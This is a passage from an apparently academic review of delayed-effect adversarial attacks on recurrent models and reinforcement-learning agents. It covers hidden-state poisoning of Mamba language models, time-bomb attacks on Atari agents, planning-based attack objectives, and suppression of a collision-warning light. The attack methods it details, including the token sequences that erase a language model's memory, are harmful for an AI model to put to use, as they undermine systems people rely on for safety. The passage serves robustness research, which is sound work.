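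This kind of growth need not be harmful. In the walker tasks, the largest exponent was positive but the sum of all the exponents was negative, which indicates chaos. Nearby states separate but stay within a limited region, so two runs can have completely different leg positions while both keep walking.

Chaos is also hard for an attacker to use, because any random disturbance grows at about the same rate as the perturbation. To cause a particular failure at a particular time, the attacker has to know the state and predict the noise more precisely than the size of the perturbation. This is possible in a deterministic simulator. On a real robot, the attacker could perhaps change what happens later without being able to choose how.

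### Forks

An early perturbation can have a lasting effect even where every small disturbance dies out. Suppose an agent reaches a fork and turns left if a score is negative and right if it is positive. The score would be −0.02, but an altered image raises it by 0.05, so the agent turns right. Inside each corridor the agent steers back to the centre after any disturbance, and the Jacobians shrink all small differences, but the attacked and unattacked runs still end up in different rooms because they took different corridors.

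The product of Jacobians does not capture this because it describes the effects of very small changes. The change of 0.05 in the score altered the turn, but a change of 0.001 would not have.

A hidden state can contain a fork too. The one-number memory

h(t+1) = tanh(3h(t))

settles at about 0.995 or −0.995, depending on whether it starts above or below zero. From −0.02 it reaches −0.99 in five steps. If an attacker adds 0.05 at the start, it begins at 0.03 instead and settles at the positive value. Once it has settled, each step reduces a small disturbance to about 3% of its size, so the memory that now preserves the attacker's change would quickly erase another one of 0.05. Such a memory can also stay dormant if the rest of the network does not use the stored value until some later input makes it relevant. The fork in the corridor has no such quiet period, unless the wrong turn looks like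 an acceptable route.

An attack with delayed effects works best when the model is almost undecided between actions that lead to very different futures. The strategically timed attack of Lin and colleagues instead waits until the policy strongly prefers one action. This rule finds steps where an error is likely to do immediate harm, but it would miss a fork in a maze where two actions look equally good to the policy and only one leads to the exit.

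### Overwriting the memory of a language model

Most language models are Transformers, which can look back at every earlier token (a word or part of a word) in their input. Mamba, a recurrent alternative, reads each token once and keeps only a hidden state:

h(t) = A(t)·h(t−1) + B(t)·x(t)

This has the same form as the one-number memory, except that the model computes A(t) from the current token. For a component that decays at rate 1, A(t) equals exp(−Δ), where the token determines Δ. A token with Δ = 0.01 leaves 99% of the component, and a token with Δ = 3 leaves 5%. Six tokens with Δ = 3 would leave about one part in 66 million.

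Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, used this property to erase what a model had read. They first searched for six-token sequences that would make the state of Mamba's first layer almost independent of the preceding text. When the best sequence followed a text, the resulting state had a cosine similarity of 0.997 to the state after the sequence alone, where 1 means the two states point in the same direction.

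In a test of the effect on answers, models read the abstract of a scientific paper, a short hand-written passage, and six unrelated abstracts, then answered true-or-false questions about the first abstract. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 0.242 without the passage and between 0.017 and 0.200 with it, depending on which of seven versions it read. Five of the versions reduced its accuracy significantly, by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. Mamba's accuracy was only 61.5% to begin with, where guessing gives 50%, so it had little room to fall. SmolLM3-3B, a Transformer of similar size, scored close to 1 throughout.

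An instruction to forget does not fully explain the drop in Mamba's score. In a larger set of passages, one with harmless content lowered the score by 5.4 points, and a near-identical one about deletion lowered it by 7.5. Overwriting the first layer does not explain all of the damage either, since sequences that an automated search had optimised to overwrite that layer mostly did less harm than the hand-written passages. The damage followed activity in the middle layers much more closely, with a correlation of −0.97 between the score and the size of one layer's output.

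This is good evidence that the perturbation's effect persists. The abstracts averaged 261 tokens, so almost 1,600 clean tokens separated the passage from the questions. Mamba cannot access the passage again after processing it, whereas a Transformer would still have it in its input, so the attack window would still be open.

The experiment is not evidence of dormancy, because nobody tested the model's behaviour during those 1,600 tokens. Mamba probably lost the information as soon as it had read the passage, and a question asked then would have revealed the loss. A test of dormancy would have to give the model other tasks in the interval and find that it performed them normally. Erasure is also unusual in that nothing the attacker wrote has to survive until the questions, since later text cannot restore the lost abstract. The unattacked model does have to remember the abstract until then,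 or the two runs would give equally poor answers.

### Early and late perturbations

An early perturbation leaves more time both for harm to accumulate and for the perturbation's influence to fade. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, let attackers learn the best timing. The targets were three policies for CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole and earns one point per step, up to 500. At each step, the attacker could give up one point to force the action that the target's value estimates ranked lowest. At the end of the episode, the attacker received the points that the target had failed to earn.

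All three attackers concentrated on the initial steps. Against a deep Q-network, the attacker used an average of 6.95 perturbations, and the target lost 491 of its 500 points. Behzadan and Hsu say this focus on early steps contradicts an assumption they attribute to Lin and colleagues, that perturbations work best near the end of an episode. But Lin and colleagues' rule does not consider how late a step is.

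The result is also weaker evidence about early steps than it seems. The reward counts the steps for which the pole stays up, so the attacker always gains more from a quick fall than from a slow one. A loss of 491 points means that the pole fell after about nine steps, of which the attacker had perturbed around seven. These perturbations were early because the episode had hardly any later steps. The experiment shows that an attacker with complete control of the actions can topple a pole quickly, but not whether an early perturbation does harm after a clean interval.

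The backdoor experiments of Huang, Liang and colleagues include a more useful comparison, because the trigger, a sphere, was visible for a fixed 16% of the episode. TD-MPC2 lost 17.3% of its return when the sphere appeared at the start, 17.9% in the middle and 15.2% at the end, roughly as expected if the harm stopped when the sphere disappeared. For R2-Dreamer, on a different task, a sphere at the start or in the middle eliminated all successes, and one at the end eliminated 75% of them. Each condition had ten episodes, so the difference between 75% and 100% may come down to two or three episodes.

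Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested how the timing of evasion attacks affects four agents related to DreamerV3. They perturbed every frame, only the first half of the episode, only the second half, or every second, fourth or sixth frame. Their five attacks aimed to change the action probabilities, make the actions more random, lower the agent's estimate of its future reward, displace its hidden state, or make that state conflict with the world model's predictions. The table below gives average scores, as fractions of the maximum, for two of the agents on four simulated control tasks over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.12. The "attacks" columns average the five attacks.

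| Frames perturbed | R2-Dreamer: noise | R2-Dreamer: attacks | Dreamer-InfoNCE: noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| First half | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Second half | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Every second | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Every fourth | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Altering frames in the first half did more harm than altering the same number in the second. The other two agents showed the same pattern under the attack that set the hidden state against the world model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that enter the hidden state early and influence decisions after the attack has stopped.

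However, the scores cover the whole episode, including the half under attack, and they fit two explanations equally well. If R2-Dreamer's unattacked score is about 0.96, it lost 0.25 under the first-half attack and 0.18 under the second-half attack, which together nearly equal the 0.44 it lost when every frame was altered. The first-half loss may be 0.07 larger because the attack continued to do harm in the clean second half. Or the agent may be easier to disrupt at the start, perhaps while a walker is still getting up to speed, and recover as soon as the images are clean. The reward from the clean half alone would help to decide between the two.

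Confirming a delayed effect would not show whether it persisted through the model's hidden state or through the position of the body. A walker that is lying on the ground at the halfway point will lose reward whatever its hidden state contains. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also leaves open how much of the damage in these experiments passes through corrupted memory. An experimenter could find out by resetting only the hidden state at the end of the attack window in one test, and only the body in another.

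The results for spaced-out frames suggest that recovery is often fast. Altering every second frame lowered R2-Dreamer's score by about 0.22, half the loss from altering every frame. Altering every fourth frame lowered it by only about 0.03, compared with the 0.11 expected if the loss were proportional. Three clean frames in a row were apparently enough to undo most of the effect, which is discouraging for an attacker who can alter only one frame. But these attacks chose each perturbation for its effect on the model at that same frame. Displacing the hidden state as far as possible also did less harm than attacking the model's reward estimate, leaving R2-Dreamer with a score of 0.72 rather than 0.68 in the first-half condition. A large displacement does little for the attacker if the next few clean frames correct it.

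## Perturbing one frame to change a later action

An attacker can choose a perturbation for its effect on a later step instead of the present one. Zhao and colleagues seem to have been the first to try this on reinforcement learning agents, in a 2019 preprint and a shorter, peer-reviewed version for a 2020 workshop. They called it the time-bomb attack and gave the example of an attacker who wants a self-driving truck full of explosive fuel to crash in five seconds, so that the attacker has time to get out of the way.

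### From watching to attacking

The attacker in these experiments can watch an agent play and alter the frame it is about to receive, but cannot change frames already in the agent's memory. The attacker knows nothing about the agent's network or training algorithm and cannot use its training environment, which rules out Huang and colleagues' method of training a substitute policy on the same game.

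Zhao and colleagues instead recorded 500 episodes of a deep Q-network playing and used them to train a sequence-to-sequence model, a type of network common in machine translation that turns one sequence into another. The model takes the agent's recent frames and actions, along with the current frame, and predicts each of the next ten actions. To choose how many past steps to include, the researchers tested every length up to 50, using 1% of the full training time for each, and kept the most accurate. They trained on 90% of the recordings and measured accuracy on the rest. A second version of the model predicted only the next action.

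| Game | Accuracy, next action | Accuracy, next ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 93% | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% |
| Pong | 97% | 97% |

The model then stands in for the agent. Let pₙ(a) be the probability that the model assigns to action a at n steps from now, and let a* be the action with the highest probability. With the usual loss, the fast gradient sign method gives the perturbation

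η = ε · sign(∇ₛ[−log pₙ(a*)])

where the gradient is taken with respect to the current frame s alone. If n = 5 and the model predicts "up" for five steps from now, the attacker changes the present frame so as to make that prediction less likely. Projected gradient descent uses the same loss. The attacker adds η to the frame that the real agent receives and leaves every later frame alone.

The delay experiments tested the attack on agents that the predictive model had not learned from. One was trained with A2C, which learns a policy and a value estimate together, and the other with Rainbow, an extended version of the deep Q-network. The attack therefore had to transfer from the predictive model to an agent, and also from one training algorithm to another.

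### Success rates by delay

The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent's action changed at the intended step. A delay of 0 refers to the action the agent takes when it sees the altered frame. PGD stands for projected gradient descent and FGSM for the fast gradient sign method. The l-infinity budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Delay | Pong: Rainbow, PGD | Pong: Rainbow, FGSM | Pong: A2C, PGD | Pong: A2C, FGSM | Space Invaders: Rainbow, PGD | Space Invaders: Rainbow, FGSM | Space Invaders: A2C, PGD | Space Invaders: A2C, FGSM |
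|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 57 | 68 | 61 | 93 | 57 | 70 | 89 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 64 | 52 | 89 | 4 | 83 | 79 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 50 | 62 | 79 | 8 | 85 | 83 |
| 3 | 14 | 16 | 76 | 57 | 48 | 12 | 83 | 81 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 72 | 63 | 58 | 10 | 85 | 77 |
| 5 | 8 | 22 | 57 | 70 | 78 | 8 | 83 | 77 |
| 6 | 16 | 10 | 69 | 66 | 81 | 4 | 85 | 77 |
| 7 | 16 | 14 | 62 | 66 | 72 | 4 | 89 | 80 |
| 8 | 28 | 10 | 70 | 65 | 76 | 16 | 81 | 78 |
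| 9 | 18 | 26 | 64 | 56 | 82 | 12 | 79 | 77 |

Each figure is an average over 20 runs. Most of the figures are not multiples of five, so a run must have included more than one attempt, but the researchers don't give the number of attempts or error bars for this table.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that A2C is easier to attack than Rainbow because Rainbow is a more complex algorithm, and that Pong is harder to attack than Space Invaders. They also report success rates above 70% for all agents and games at budgets above 0.7. The workshop version cites a success rate "as high as 93%" for the time-bomb attack, but that figure is for a delay of 0. The highest rate at a nonzero delay is 89%.

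The delays are also short. For Atari agents, the game usually runs at 60 frames a second and the agent makes one decision every four frames (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021, *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*). A delay of nine steps therefore lasts 0.6 seconds, whereas the truck example would need a delay of about 75 steps.

### The inference and its premises

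The argument for a time bomb runs roughly like this:

1. The model predicts the agent's next ten actions accurately.
2. A perturbation that changes the model's prediction for a later step will therefore tend to change the agent's real action at that step.
3. In the experiments, the agent's later actions did often change, although the attacker altered only one frame.
4. Random noise would not have had this effect.
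5. So an attacker can make an agent misbehave at a chosen time by altering one frame.

The accuracy figures are good, but they come from ordinary play, so they do not show that the model has learned how changing the current frame would alter the agent's later actions. A Pong agent may repeat the same few movements for long stretches, and a model could predict these mostly from the agent's past actions, which the attacker does not change. It would help to know the accuracy of a much simpler rule, such as always predicting the last action again. All the published accuracies are also for the deep Q-network, not for the two agents in the delay table.

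Zhao and colleagues reported that when they perturbed frame after frame to lower an agent's score, the attack became less effective as it went on. They suspected that it had pushed the agent into situations the model had never seen. A delayed attack has the same problem after a single perturbation, because the agent must leave its usual path to reach the target step in a different situation, and the recordings contain little or nothing about what it does off that path.

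The success rates include any change of action. The attacks were untargeted, so the table is not evidence that an attacker can trigger a particular action later. In Pong, many changes would make no difference. Kos and Song checked the game's six actions by hand and found only three distinct effects: moving the paddle up, moving it down and leaving it still. A switch from one "up" action to the other counts as a success for the attacker, although the paddle moves exactly as before.

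An attack that changes later actions may still do no harm. Zhao and colleagues were surprised that sending an agent down a different path often did little damage to its score, which they attribute to the score being a running total over the whole game. Many of the changed actions may also have been about as good as the original ones, as when a truck brakes slightly earlier than it otherwise would.

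### What happens before the target step

The attack's objective does not require the agent to behave normally until the target step, though an attacker could add that condition. The table also omits the actions between the perturbed frame and the target step, so it cannot show a dormancy period.

A dormancy period would have been impossible for some agents at the longer delays. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard input for Atari agents as the four most recent frames. If the A2C and Rainbow agents used this input, it still contained the altered frame at delays 0 to 3, so only delays 4 to 9 test a delayed effect.

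Suppose also that Rainbow had no other memory, always took the action with the highest value, and played a game without randomness. The altered frame could then change an action at delay 4 or later only by changing one of the first four actions. This would apply to between 58% and 82% of attempts in Space Invaders with projected gradient descent. The attack would have changed the agent's behavior early, with later consequences, rather than having no effect until the later action.

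Neither the time-bomb attack nor the enchanting attack is a special case of the other, although Zhao and colleagues call their method a general case of the enchanting attack. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the enchanting attacker aims for a specific action and plans again at every step, whereas the time-bomb attacker cannot correct anything after the first frame and accepts any changed action at the end.

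### Noise and the size of the budget

The premise about random noise has the least support, because the researchers never tested noise at any delay. When they perturbed every frame, noise lowered the agents' scores about as much as the gradient attacks did. In their preprint, gradient attacks changed more actions than noise of the same size, but that comparison covers only CartPole and only the immediate action. The paper's conclusion that gradient attacks work better than noise when the effect is delayed goes beyond this evidence.

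Other researchers have found noise much weaker than gradient attacks. Tekgul and Marchal attacked agents trained by three algorithms on three Atari games, with full access to the agents. At a budget of 0.01, the gradient attacks reduced almost every agent to its worst possible score, while noise caused no significant drop. Zhao and colleagues' finding may therefore reflect imprecise gradients, since theirs came from an imitation of a different agent. It does not show that earlier attacks were barely better than noise, as the preprint suggests. Kos and Song had already made that comparison in 2017 and found that noise did far worse.

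Noise might still be effective at a budget of 0.3. Kos and Song found that noise of 0.05 or more on every frame severely damaged their Pong agent's play. A budget of 0.3 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 76 of the 255 levels of grey. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 frame by that much gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 25. In the preprint's experiments on scores, a norm of 0.8 on each frame made a Pong agent fail, and a norm of 4 began to affect agents in Space Invaders. The delayed attack altered only one frame, but its budget allowed a much larger change to that frame.

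The workshop version shows a Pong frame with a perturbation too faint to see, and Zhao and colleagues write that it triggered an adversarial action in the future. The perturbation's l-infinity norm is 0.01, one thirtieth of the budget in the table. The earlier preprint contains the same picture but says only that the perturbation changed the agent's action, without mentioning a delay. Even if the workshop version's description is right, one example cannot show how often an invisible perturbation works.

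### Chance and the A2C agent

A2C's rates hardly depend on the delay. In Pong they average 65% with projected gradient descent and 62% with the fast gradient sign method, and the directly attacked action (delay 0) changed about as often as the action nine steps later. The attack could work equally well at every delay, or A2C's actions could have differed that often without the attack.

Zhao and colleagues did not estimate that base rate, and the calculation here uses assumed action probabilities. The first question is whether A2C chose its actions at random. The forum thread *`rllib rollout` command seems to be training the network, not evaluating* concerns the software library that the researchers used. An answer there explains that A3C, a close relative of A2C, draws its actions from a probability distribution, unlike a deep Q-network, and that users may want to keep this randomness when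 they evaluate such agents. Zhao and colleagues turned "random exploration" off, but do not say whether A2C still drew its actions at random.

Suppose it did. Take a Pong agent that chooses the best movement 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time, and that splits each choice evenly between the two equivalent actions. Its six probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and four times 0.05. Two independent draws then differ with probability

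1 − (2 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.05²) = 0.67

So an agent that plays sensibly, under no attack at all, could produce the Pong figures.

In Space Invaders, which also has six actions, A2C's rates average 82% and 80%, close to the 83% expected from six equally likely actions. After a few random actions, two runs of the game are in different situations, so the comparison depends more on how often the agent uses each action over the whole game. Those frequencies are probably much more even than the agent's action probabilities in any one situation, where a trained agent would usually favor some actions over others.

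If A2C did not draw its actions at random and the game was repeatable, then the later actions would not have changed without an attack, so the perturbation must have caused the changes. Noise could still change later actions often, because any disturbance that sends the game down a different path can do so. Young and Pugeault found that in simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, a tiny disturbance changed DreamerV3's later movements but did not reduce its total reward.

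Over delays 1 to 9 in Space Invaders, projected gradient descent changed Rainbow's action 74% of the time on average, and the fast gradient sign method only 9%. For A2C, the averages were 84% and 79%. Since the choice of method made much less difference for A2C than for Rainbow, A2C's high rates probably have little to do with the perturbation's design.

This would also explain why A2C looked so vulnerable. Such and colleagues found, with some caveats, that agents that represent their policy directly, as A2C does, coped better with noisy observations than other kinds did. That result doesn't suggest that A2C should be especially vulnerable. Resisting noise is different from resisting a computed attack, but Rainbow's greater complexity is still a weak explanation for the gap, because random action choice could produce the same one.

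### The best evidence for the attack

Rainbow's results in Space Invaders are much harder to dismiss. With the fast gradient sign method, its later actions changed in only 4% to 16% of attempts, so they almost certainly would have changed rarely without an attack. The same figures make it unlikely that any large perturbation would have worked regardless of its content. The fast gradient sign method normally moves every pixel by the full 0.3, so its perturbations should have been at least as large as those from projected gradient descent, which changed 48% to 89% of later actions.

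The attacker achieved this by altering one frame, without access to the agent, using a model trained only on a different agent's play. If the result is sound, it is a striking case of transfer. Zhao and colleagues call theirs the first fully black-box attack on reinforcement learning agents. This is debatable because *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) appeared some months earlier and also attacked agents using stand-in models trained on related tasks. Whether theirs was first does not affect the result about delays.

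Two doubts remain about this result. The fast gradient sign method is not random noise, and its perturbations may happen to be ones that Rainbow ignores. Projected gradient descent may also just be better at changing one of the first few actions, after which the game takes a different course. The effect would then persist, but the attacker would have no control over its timing. The effect also did not appear in Pong, where the same method changed Rainbow's later actions only 14% of the time on average.

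No independent group appears to have repeated the delay experiment. Later papers have cited the work for other reasons. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025), for example, describes it as a strong black-box attack based on predicting future actions and does not mention the time bomb. In separate research on brief attacks, *Understanding Minimal Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* limits the attacker to a few consecutive steps and finds situations in which perturbing an agent at scattered key moments does too little damage. This gives some reason to doubt that a single well-chosen frame is usually enough, although the paper measures performance rather than changes to a chosen later action.

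### Controls that would settle the question

The experiment is easy to extend because an Atari game can be saved and restarted from the same point. From each saved point, an experimenter could run the agent with no attack, with random noise, and with the computed perturbation, then compare the actions at every delay. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) proposes a suitable method for agents in general, measuring each effect against an actual run whose random draws were recorded. For A2C, the experimenter would need to record the random draws behind each action as well as those of the game.

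For a fair comparison with the fast gradient sign method, the random noise should move each pixel by exactly 0.3, up or down at random. Noise that changes each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε is smaller, with an l2 norm only about 58% as large as that of a perturbation that moves every pixel by the full ε. *BadWAM* (2026), a study of attacks on robot models that predict future images along with actions, includes this smaller noise as a control and found that its computed attacks did consistently more damage.

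A separate test is needed to show whether the attacker controls the timing. The experimenter would compute a perturbation for one delay, say five steps, and record changes in the agent's actions at all ten. If the attacker controls the timing, changes should be most frequent at the fifth step. If the rates are the same whichever delay the attacker aims for, the perturbation changes the course of the game without controlling when the agent's actions change. The same runs would show whether the agent's earlier actions matched those in the unattacked run, and so whether the attack had a dormancy period.

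To test the claim about particular actions, the attacker should name the target action in advance, and the experimenter should treat equivalent actions as the same. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 75% success rate and a 65% base rate requires about 330 attempts in each condition, which is easy to run in a simulator. Repeating the experiment at a budget of 0.01 would show whether the perturbation pictured in the workshop version was typical or a lucky find.

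## Optimisation objectives that place the harm at a later time

The time-bomb attack targets one future action and does not constrain the actions before it. An attacker can instead assign each step a target output and a weight, so that the objective favours normal behaviour at some steps and failure at others.

### The weighted objective

Take a recurrent model with output function f and state update g. The attacker chooses the perturbations η(0), η(1), …, η(T) that minimise

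w(0)ℓ(0) + w(1)ℓ(1) + … + w(T)ℓ(T)

subject to

h(t+1) = g(x(t) + η(t), h(t))

‖η(t)‖ ≤ ε(t)

The loss ℓ(t) measures how far the output f(x(t) + η(t), h(t)) is from the one the attacker wants at step t, and the weight w(t) sets how much that step matters. Joe and colleagues use this objective with the same budget ε at every step. A budget that varies with time is needed to describe a delayed attack. For the steering controller, the settings might be:

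| Steps | Stretch | Desired steering | Weight | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attack window | Normal | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1–60 | Dormancy period | Normal | 0.1 | 0 |
| 61–70 | Effect window | Too wide | 1 | 0 |

The weights and targets determine when the harm occurs (the effect window), but only the budgets determine when the attacker must stop altering inputs (the end of the attack window). Most published attacks use weights to time the harm but have budgets that allow changes throughout, so the attacker is still altering inputs when the harm occurs.

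The weights also determine how much later harm the attacker will give up to keep early effects small. In the table, the weights total 6.1 for steps 0 to 60 and 10 for the effect window. If the early weights were much larger, the attacker's best option might be to do nothing.

Another disadvantage of late losses is that the gradient of ℓ(61) with respect to η(0) fades with the delay, just as the perturbation's influence does. If the memory keeps 90% of a change at each step, about 0.2% is left after 60 steps. Projected gradient descent with an l-infinity budget usually uses only the sign of the gradient, so a late loss on its own still produces full-sized steps. But when the attacker adds it to the losses from earlier steps, the earlier losses will usually determine the sign. The weight on the effect window may therefore have to be very large to compensate.

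### A three-step example

Suppose a model brakes whenever its score exceeds 0.8. At each step it reads two numbers, p and q. The first affects the score immediately, and the second goes into memory:

score(t) = p(t) + h(t)

h(t+1) = 0.9h(t) + q(t)

The true inputs are all 0 and the memory starts at 0, so the model never brakes. An attacker wants it to brake at step 3 and may change p and q by a combined 0.5 at step 1 and again at step 2. The input at step 3 is clean.

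A greedy attacker maximises the current score, so it puts everything into p. A planning attacker considers only the score at step 3, which equals 0.9q(1) + q(2), so it puts everything into q.

| Attacker | Score at step 1 | Score at step 2 | Score at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Planning | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The greedy attacker uses its whole budget without effect, because 0.5 never crosses the threshold and p does not change the memory. The planning attacker makes the model brake on a clean input after two steps of normal behaviour.

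Here too, the attacker's choice at step 2 depends on the weights. If all three steps counted equally, the attacker would still choose q at step 1, since it raises two later scores, but at step 2 p and q would be worth the same. Choosing p would bring the score at step 2 to 1.0, so the model would brake a step early, while the attacker was still altering its input. With any smaller weight on step 2, the attacker would choose q.

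### Attacking a live stream

The planning attacker in this example knew all the inputs in advance. On a live stream, the attacker cannot change past inputs and has not yet seen future ones. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting trade-off, in which the attacker observes more of the sequence as it proceeds but has less of it left to alter.

Researchers tested a live attack on a network that recognises ten spoken commands in one-second recordings. The attacker could add five bursts of noise, each lasting 0.01 seconds, and chose only when to play them. An offline optimiser first found effective times for the bursts in more than 20,000 complete recordings, using only the recogniser's answers and confidence scores. The researchers then trained a recurrent network to predict those times from the part of the recording heard so far. This network revised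 its estimates every 0.01 seconds and played each burst when its estimated time arrived.

At the highest noise level, the live attack changed the recognised word in 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the best offline attack. Having to act early explains little of this gap. The live bursts differed from the offline optimiser's choices by an average of 0.1135 seconds, and the network's estimates were still off by 0.1091 seconds after it had processed the whole recording. The larger problem was imitating the optimiser, whose choices for the same recording varied from run to run.

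Only the final answer counts in this task, so w is 1 at the last step and 0 before it. The harm comes late only because the recogniser gives no answer until the recording ends, when all five bursts are still part of its input.

### Substitutes for the unknown future

Joe and colleagues extended the live attack to models that produce an output at every step. At step t, their attacker minimises

ℓ(t) + E[ℓ(t+1) + … + ℓ(t+K)]

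where K is the lookahead and E is an average over possible future inputs. The attacker computes perturbations for all K + 1 steps with projected gradient descent, applies only the first, and solves the problem again when the next input arrives.

The researchers compared four attackers, which differ in how they treat future inputs. The greedy attacker ignores them and minimises ℓ(t) alone. The clairvoyant attacker knows the true future inputs, which is impossible in practice but gives an upper limit for comparison. The predictive attacker generates likely inputs with a second recurrent network trained on similar sequences. The IID (independent and identically distributed) attacker draws them at random from past data, ignoring their order.

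The tests used six datasets. In two of them, the model read an image column by column and classified it after each column, choosing between handwritten 3s and 8s or among ten kinds of clothing. The other four involved using hourly records to predict whether a hospital patient would die, identifying a person from how they walk, steering a car from camera images, and predicting a building's electricity use. The attacked models were LSTM networks, with convolutional layers added for the camera images. The attacker had white-box access and tried to make each model's output follow a target that changed over time.

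For the four classification tasks, success was the share of steps at which a model gave the target label. At the largest budget in each test, the predictive attack averaged 98% of the clairvoyant attack's success and 138% of the greedy attack's. The IID attack reached 93% of the predictive attack's performance. These averages may not hold at smaller budgets.

The IID result suggests that an attacker gains more from simulating the victim's memory than from forecasting its inputs. Even with the wrong future inputs, the attacker's calculation includes how g carries the present change forward. The IID attack came closest to the predictive one on the hospital records, and Joe and colleagues suspect that the model for those records relied heavily on inputs from hours earlier.

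They also degraded the predictive attacker's forecasts by mixing them with random noise in a ratio of 60 to 40. The table gives the success rates at one budget per task.

| Task | Greedy | Predictive | Predictive, spoiled forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Clothing | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Hospital records | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Walking movements | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

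Planning helped most on the hospital records, where it raised the attack's success by 63%. Joe and colleagues conclude that the predictive attack beats the greedy one even with poor forecasts, but on the walking data the predictive attack with poor forecasts did slightly worse than the greedy one.

The attack depended more on knowing the victim's weights. When the attacker knew only the architecture and computed perturbations on a separately trained copy, success fell to 63% of the white-box level on average, and to 39% on the walking data.

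### Why lookahead has an optimum

Attack success rose with the lookahead length K up to a point and then fell. A longer lookahead takes into account more of the later outputs that the present perturbation can influence. But the forecasting network predicts each input from its earlier predictions, so errors accumulate. Past a certain distance, the predicted inputs differ too much from those the model will actually receive, and including their losses in the objective makes the present perturbation less effective.

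A delayed attack also requires a minimum lookahead. An attacker who perturbs the steering controller at step 0 has to simulate 61 further steps before the sum includes any of the effect window. With K = 40, every loss in the sum would favour normal steering, so the best choice would be not to perturb the input. The attack is feasible only if the forecasts remain useful over the whole delay, or if the victim's memory matters so much more than its inputs that poor forecasts are sufficient.

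The steering experiment shows how short the feasible delays may be. Each sequence contained 20 images and lasted 0.67 seconds, and in the test with spoiled forecasts the lookahead was 16 images, about half a second. Computing one perturbation took 0.25 seconds, but a new image arrived roughly every 0.03 seconds, so the attack could not have kept up with a real camera on that hardware. It was fast enough for the hospital data, which arrive every hour, and the electricity data, which arrive every ten minutes.

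### Time windows and surprises

The time-window objective of Joe and colleagues is the closest to what a delayed attack needs. The loss penalises deviation from the attacker's output inside a chosen interval, with a weight of 1, and deviation from the correct output outside it, with a weight of τ. They set the interval to the last quarter of the sequence, which would be the final twelve hours of a 48-hour hospital record.

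Without this objective, the predictive attack caused errors well before the interval, whereas with it the errors rose once the interval began. Changing τ traded damage inside the interval against correct outputs outside it, as expected from the weights.

This is good evidence that the attacker can control when the errors occur, but not that the harm persists. The attacker could alter every input, including those in the last quarter. An attacker who waited until then and used the greedy method would also have produced late errors, and a comparison with such an attacker would show how much the early perturbations contributed. Setting the budget to zero for the last quarter, while keeping everything else the same, would test delay directly.

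Their surprise objective rewards an abrupt error but does not specify when it should occur. The attacker minimises the mean loss over the sequence minus the largest loss, where loss now means the error relative to the correct output. If a model's errors over four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the largest exceeds the mean by 0.6. If all four errors are 0.9, the difference is zero, although the model performs much worse overall.

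On the steering data, the surprise objective made this difference 2.09 times as large as the ordinary predictive and greedy attacks did. A sudden error gives a driver less time to react than a gradual one of the same size. But a sudden error at the first step would score just as well on this objective, so an attacker who wants to avoid noticeable errors at the start has to combine it with a time window.

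Joe and colleagues also compared their predictive attack with Gong and colleagues' imitation network on sequences where only the last output matters. The predictive attack achieved 88% to 100% of the offline attack's performance, and the imitation network achieved 24% to 94%. The imitation network is still useful where speed matters, because it doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

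### Planning ahead against a collision warning

In *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020) directly measured the value of early perturbations by varying how long before the target interval the attacker could begin. They attacked a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating an object's position and speed from noisy measurements. The filter combines each new measurement with its previous estimate, so the estimate serves as the hidden state. The car's warning light turns red if the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead is too short for the estimated closing speed.

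The attacker could falsify the camera's measurements of distance and speed but not the radar's. The objective penalised large changes to the measurements, lights in the target interval that differed from those the attacker wanted, and any change to the lights before that interval. As in the predictive attack, the attacker forecast future measurements, solved for the whole remaining sequence of changes, applied the first one and then solved again.

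In one simulated scenario, a car travelling at 27 metres per second approaches another from behind, which is travelling at 17. The simulation runs at 20 steps per second, and the red light should come on at step 98. Without the attack, the simulated driver brakes 1.2 seconds after the light comes on, 14.57 metres from the other car, and needs 12.76 metres to avoid hitting it. When the attacker suppresses the light for ten steps, the driver brakes at 9.58 metres, which is too late.

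The other scenario is a false alarm, in which nothing is wrong but a second car follows 7 metres behind. The attacker has to turn the light red for 40 steps to make the driver brake for long enough to cause a rear-end collision, and can miss at most the first two. The table shows how many target lights each attack missed and how many earlier lights it changed, for different amounts of time before the target interval. The greedy attacker always pushed the measurements as far as possible towards the goal.

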